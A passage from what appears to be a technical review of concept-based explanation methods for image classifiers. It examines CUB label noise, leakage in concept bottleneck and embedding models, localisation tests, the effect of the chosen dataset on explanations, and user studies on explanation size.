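The share of harmful orders overstates the problem because it counts even the smallest increase. With only the first loss, the largest increase during correction averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from full correction in the untreated models. Adding the second loss reduced it to 0.0004. These are averages over all images, so some birds may be affected much more.

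### Swapping concepts between images

Most evidence on whether correcting concepts improves predictions comes from networks trained with concepts. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) instead edited the concepts of an already trained network, which classifies pictures of faces as real or fake. Their method uses no concept labels and finds two vectors for each of 16 concepts. One detects the concept, and the other is the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

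The method writes each activation as a base, which lies exactly on every concept detector's decision boundary, plus a weighted sum of the second kind of vector. In the swapping test, the researchers keep a source image's base but replace its coefficients in that sum with a target image's. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the source has base (1, 1) and coefficients 2 and 0, and the target has coefficients 0 and 4. The swap changes the source activation from (3, 1) to (1, 5). If the concepts drive the prediction, the detector should now give the target's answer.

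It did so for 87.3% of pairs, but many pairs agree before the swap because the detector has only two answers. About 78% of the test images are fake, so if the pairs were random and the detector mostly right, about 66% would have agreed anyway. The swap would then have changed the answer in at least 63% of the remaining pairs. This is substantial evidence that the coefficients carry much of the information behind the prediction, though weaker evidence than the 87.3% figure suggests.

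In a second test, Vanian and colleagues added or removed concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, which corrected the prediction in 99.8% of cases. The researchers chose these edits to push the prediction towards a label they already knew, whereas a doctor who corrects a finding on an X-ray is fixing a concept that the model misread. Several of the concepts, such as "fake mouth" and "real eyes", also include the answer in their names, so a person would have to decide whether the picture was fake before correcting them.

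The detector's weights never changed, so the edits succeeded because of how the vectors were built, not because of further training. The study tested only one way of building them, so it can't show whether another basis would have worked as well.

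## What results on benchmark image datasets can show

Most published results on concept methods come from a few image collections, and what those results show depends on how the collections got their concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues looked at 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. CUB, a set of bird photographs, appeared in 72 of them, and the next most common datasets, AwA2 and CelebA, appeared in 22 and 21. Nobody designed these datasets for training networks on concepts, so it is often unclear which concepts matter for the label and how many of the concept labels are wrong.

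### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Images | Concept labels | What it is useful for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 312 attributes per image, usually reduced to 112 per species | Whether a method copes with many related, noisy concepts |
| AwA2 | 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal | 85 attributes, the same for every image of a class | What happens when researchers remove concepts from a complete set |
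| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities | 40 attributes, such as "smiling" | Whether vectors can separate concepts that often occur together |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 14 findings taken from medical notes | Whether results carry over to medical images |
| Coloured MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits | Exact digit and colour | Whether a basis recovers a perfect correlation |
| dSprites | Simple drawn shapes | Exact shape, size, position and angle | Whether a basis is reliable when concepts are weakly related |
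| FunnyBirds | Generated birds in 50 classes | Exact type of beak, eye, foot, tail and wing | Whether an explanation changes when one part changes |
| ImageNet | Everyday photographs, usually in 1,000 classes | None | Whether a method works on a large, varied dataset |

The link between concepts and labels also varies between datasets. In the version of dSprites that Raman and colleagues use, the label is an image's concept values read as a binary number, so the concepts determine it exactly. On CheXpert they predict "no condition" from 13 of the findings, so the label is close to a summary of the concepts. ImageNet has no concept labels, so every concept result on it depends on a second dataset, a text model or people's judgement.

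### Planted concepts and human labels

When researchers generate the images, they know the value of every concept and can change one concept at a time. This let Erogullari and colleagues find that removing a timestamp had damaged a classifier's ability to recognise blonde hair. With photographs labelled by people, a poor result could come from the method, the labels or a missing concept.

Skirzyński and colleagues built their robot pictures to separate these causes. They choose the rule that sorts the robots into two types, and they control how often each body part appears and how visible it is. They can also give a model the true concept values in a table, which removes all errors in detecting concepts.

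Their second benchmark uses pictures of completed Sudoku puzzles. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If a network wrongly rejects each concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of the valid boards. Task accuracy can therefore be mediocre even when concept accuracy is very high, the labels are perfect and the concept set is complete.

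*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses images built so that the reason for each label is known. The images are made from a set of 16 abstract patterns, and each of the three classes has two rules about which patterns must be present or absent. Every image satisfies exactly one rule, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right reason as well as the right class.

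Planted concepts are usually easier to find than real ones. A pattern pasted onto a plain background is never partly hidden, whereas grass in a photograph may cover an animal's legs. A method's failure on such pictures is informative because it has few explanations other than a flaw in the method. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on photographs.

### How CUB came to have one concept vector per species

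For the original CUB labels, one crowdworker per photograph marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The attributes form 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern. The crowdworkers were not bird experts, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

Koh and colleagues reduced this noise in two steps:

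1. For each species, they took a majority vote on every attribute.
2. They kept only the attributes that were then present in at least 10 species, which left 112.

They acknowledge that the vote goes wrong when a part is hidden or when birds of the same species look different because of sex or age. Suppose 60% of a species' pictures show males with a red crown and the rest show females without one. After the vote, every female is labeled as having a red crown. If only 40% of the pictures show males, no bird gets that label.

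Each species has its own concept vector, shared by all its images, so a network can get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species. Concept accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network detects each concept separately.

The same labels affect interventions. "Correcting" a concept on CUB normally means inserting the species' value, so each correction also gives the network information about the species. Koh and colleagues reduce this effect by setting a concept to 0 if the dataset records it as not visible in the picture.

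### How often the two kinds of label agree

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with each image's original labels. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators had marked as definite removed nearly half the pairs but raised agreement only to 84%, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had seen a concept that the species label marked as absent.

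High accuracy on species-level concept labels doesn't show that a model can describe individual photographs. A concept embedding model (CEM) trained on these labels matched them 94.9% of the time but matched the per-image labels only 81.2% of the time. Copying the species-level labels would have matched the per-image labels about 82% of the time, so the model's concept predictions described individual photographs no better than a list of typical features for each species.

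Another check compared the CEM's predicted concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, with the 200 species vectors. On average, the prediction differed from the nearest species vector on only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, whereas an annotator's labels for a photograph differ from the vector for its own species on about 20. The model's output is much closer to a standard species description than an annotator's labels are.

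### Why 37.5% is a reference and not a ceiling

Saralajew and colleagues next asked how well a network could identify a species from the concepts if it detected them as the annotators did. They trained several classifiers on the annotators' concept values for each image, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly. Reported accuracies for bottleneck models and CEMs are usually above 70%.

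A model can legitimately exceed 37.5%. Suppose two species differ only in the colour of the crown, and annotators record that colour wrongly 20% of the time. A classifier given the annotations would be right 80% of the time, while a network given a clear image of the crown could always be right. Scores between 0 and 1 can also record how curved a beak is, whereas the labels only record whether it is curved. The amount of data may matter too, since the usual training set has only about 24 birds per species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a loosely defined reference band. A result far above it needs an explanation but doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

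The result also explains why papers disagree about whether CUB's concept set is complete. Marcou and colleagues treat it as complete because concept labels assigned per species predict the species perfectly, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because labels assigned per image do not. Both use the same 112 concepts, so completeness here depends on the labelling as well as the list of concepts.

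Completeness under species labels is also easy to achieve. Eight yes-or-no labels have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code even if the labels had nothing to do with birds. The same applies to AwA2, where all images of a class also share the same concept values.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

To test whether the models' predictions depend only on the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained new linear classifiers, called probes, on different parts of each model's output. If a probe on the concept scores is less accurate than the model, the model's predictions may also depend on other information. The table gives species accuracy.

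| Model and training labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on scores rounded to 0 or 1 | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Bottleneck, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With species labels, the CEM is 7.2 points more accurate than the probe on its scores. Some of this gap may not come from a bypass, because a standard bottleneck, whose head receives only concept scores, also has a gap of 3.6 points. That gap may be due to differences in how the head and the probe were trained. Comparing two probes avoids this problem. With species labels, the probe on the CEM's embeddings is 5.3 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, and with per-image labels it is 16.3 points more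 accurate. This is good evidence that the embeddings contain information about the species that the scores do not show.

Rounding the scores, a common way to limit leakage, made almost no difference to the models trained on species labels, because a list of zeros and ones can identify the species. With per-image labels, rounding reduced the CEM probe's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that the annotations support.

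Even without a bypass, the scores can carry information about the species. A score for wing colour might depend on the head, the background or the bird's overall shape. To test this, the researchers used BagNets, networks in which each feature depends only on a small square patch of the picture, called its receptive field. A concept's score was the highest cosine similarity between its vector and the features at any position. The researchers trained the networks only on the species' concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species from the scores.

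| Encoder | Area each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about the species therefore seems to come from beyond a local patch. The sweep doesn't fully isolate this cause, because changing the encoder may change more than the receptive field, and small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to detect. BagNet-33's 43% also only loosely matches the reference of 37.5%. When the same design was trained on per-image labels, the probe reached only 25%.

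The effect of training on the final label is easier to isolate because the encoder stayed the same. Adding the task loss to BagNet-33 made the probe more accurate at identifying species from the concept scores (55%, up from 43%), but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The length of the activation vector also matters, because it affects any score computed as a dot product. In a separate bottleneck, scaling the activations and concept vectors to length 1 lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Two models with similar concept accuracy can therefore pass very different amounts of information about the species to their heads.

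### Whether a score depends on the right part of the picture

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would look for, such as the wing for "white wing". CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can test this. For each concept, Saralajew and colleagues found the image patch with the highest score in BagNet-33 and checked whether that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part, in images 224 pixels wide. They tested only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

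| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the network often used the head to predict concepts about other parts. The head is especially useful for identifying a species, and once the network has identified the species, it can predict all the labels. Per-image labels reduced this problem but didn't solve it. A stricter test measured how often the peak was closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute. Per-image labels raised that result only from 52% to 57%, where chance is 50%.

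The localisation test works only for networks with local features, so the researchers also blurred body parts and measured how the scores changed. Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed 19.4% of its class predictions. The drop may be small partly because probabilities near 1 change little even when the underlying logit changes a lot. For example, when a probability falls from 0.99 to 0.956, the logit falls from 4.6 to 3.1.

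The control tests are therefore more informative. Blurring a random area lowered the score by about 0.017, and blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by about 0.031, almost as much as blurring the relevant one. Someone inspecting the CEM's scores would often see little change even though the predicted species had changed.

BagNet-33's scores responded more specifically, falling by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than with a random area. But they fell by 0.755 for head concepts and only 0.135 for the others, which again suggests that the head was standing in for other parts.

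Saralajew and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. In one, by Huang and colleagues (2024), most concepts in standard bottlenecks failed a comparable localisation test with eight different encoders. In the other, on label-free bottlenecks, scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept instead of hiding it. This requires pictures such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, but an image generator given that prompt tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The method therefore generates two pictures from the same starting noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. It averages the two where they are similar in the early steps, then lets them develop separately and keeps only the one of the blue jay. After automatic and human checks, the dataset had 38,400 pictures covering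 768 combinations of species and attribute.

A bottleneck model predicted the same concept vector for the altered blue jay as for an ordinary one, including the blue crown. Bader and colleagues found that bottlenecks trained on either kind of label, as well as several models that connect images with text, could not reliably detect the changed attributes. Poor visibility probably doesn't explain this, because the checks kept only pictures in which another model recognised the new attribute with high confidence. But the birds are unlike any in the training data, so the test mainly shows how models behave with unfamiliar combinations.

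### How the example images change an explanation

Methods that explain a finished network also depend on a dataset, because they need examples of each concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this by explaining one scene classifier with two sets of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. Both are part of Broden, a widely used collection with more than 1,190 labelled concepts.

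The explanations often differed greatly depending on the dataset. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". When the researchers labelled 123 units of the network with each dataset, 60 got very different names, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

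They also fitted a CAV in each dataset for 32 concepts reasonably common in both. Each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08. One likely reason is that the datasets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The vectors also came from trained classifiers, and vectors computed as differences of means might have agreed more closely.

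*CoProNN* (2024) used Broden's concepts to explain how a network classified ImageNet animals, and confirmed that different example sets can give very different explanations. It also found a possible reason by inspecting the pictures. The examples of "striped" came from animals such as tigers and fish, while "dotted" and "chequered" came from clothing, materials and computer drawings. The difference between the vectors for "striped" and "dotted" could therefore partly reflect the difference between animals and fabrics.

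In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues used generated images to isolate the effect of position. Concept vectors fitted to images with stripes on the left gave different results for stripes on the left and on the right, so the vectors had encoded the position of the stripes as well as the stripes themselves.

The choice of vocabulary also affects the results. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) described units of an ImageNet classifier as combinations of concepts and measured how well the descriptions predicted the units' activations. The correlation was 0.38 with 8,438 concepts chosen for the task, 0.36 with 20,000 common English words and 0.34 with the 1,000 class names. A larger vocabulary is therefore not always better, though these differences are much smaller than those between ADE20k and Pascal.

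Concepts found without labels can also depend on the dataset. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a unit may respond most strongly to two quite different kinds of input, depending on which dataset is searched for examples. Someone who sees only one dataset would give the unit a name that describes only part of what it does.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

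Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, then compared how well the concepts were detected with how well the classes being explained were predicted. They measured both by average precision, adjusted as if every concept and class were equally rare. The median was 2.3% for CUB concepts and 65.9% for CUB species. It was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes.

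The most important concepts were often among the hard ones. The explanation for "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", and all five had lower scores than "bathroom" itself.

The adjustment makes a large difference, so the 2.3% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the concept accuracies above 90% in other CUB studies. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the birds with a concept and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. If a fifth of all birds have the concept, the detector is 92% accurate. If one bird in 200 had it, as the adjustment assumes, only 7% of the detector's positive answers would be correct. This standard is severe for a concept such as "white wing", which doesn't need to identify a species by itself.

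The comparison also favours the classes, because the networks were trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on existing features. Some concepts may look hard for this reason or because their labels are noisy. Still, the result fits the CUB audit, in which networks seemed to infer the concepts from the species rather than the species from the concepts.

### How many concepts people can use

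Earlier methods used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations with fewer concepts on 125 people recruited online. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a picture, and the interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes. Participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. A separate group saw example pictures from each class instead of concepts.

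| Explanation | Concepts correctly recognised | Network's prediction guessed | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network's answer. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

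The evidence for a limit of exactly 32 concepts comes from people's preferences. Nobody did the prediction task with 64 concepts, and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. However, people took more than twice as long with 32 concepts and missed more of them. The small advantage over example pictures is also uncertain because results varied greatly between participants. The evidence supports using about 8 concepts more strongly than it supports a limit of 32.

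Canizales and colleagues later adopted the limit as a standard for their own explanations and found that most used 8 concepts or fewer. *Clarity* (2026) showed participants up to 70 concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed the prediction. Neither study tested the limit directly. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) notes a wider problem with such studies. One study found some benefit from letting people interact with concepts, but it had no comparison groups that worked without AI support, saw only the predicted label, or saw the concepts without being able to change them. The benefit could therefore have come from any part of the system.

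### What a comparison should hold fixed and report

A comparison between ways of building concept vectors should change only the construction. At a minimum, it should keep these things the same:

- The network, the layer and the preparation of the images. In the CUB audit, the CEM received whole photographs while BagNet-33 received pictures cropped around the bird, so Saralajew and colleagues compared each model's drop only with its own controls.
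- The concepts and the type of label. Results on CUB should specify whether the labels describe the species or the individual photograph.
- The example images, including the negative examples and the number of each.
- The number of concepts available and the number each decision may use.

Differences in the amount of training data also limit comparisons between datasets. Raman and colleagues trained on 60,000 images for coloured MNIST, 4,796 for CUB and 2,500 each for dSprites and CheXpert. For their intervention test on CheXpert, they used 4,000 of its 224,316 images, and they suspect that limited computing power may explain why corrections did not help. That result is therefore weak evidence about whether corrections could help on chest X-rays in general.

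Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting four results alongside task accuracy: the accuracy of a probe on the concept scores, the accuracy of a probe on any embeddings, the accuracy possible from the true concepts alone, and a localisation or occlusion test where the dataset records part positions. For CUB, concept accuracy against the per-image labels would also be useful, and it takes almost no extra computation. For vectors fitted to a finished network, the equivalent check is to repeat the fit with a second set of examples and report how much the vectors and the explanations change.
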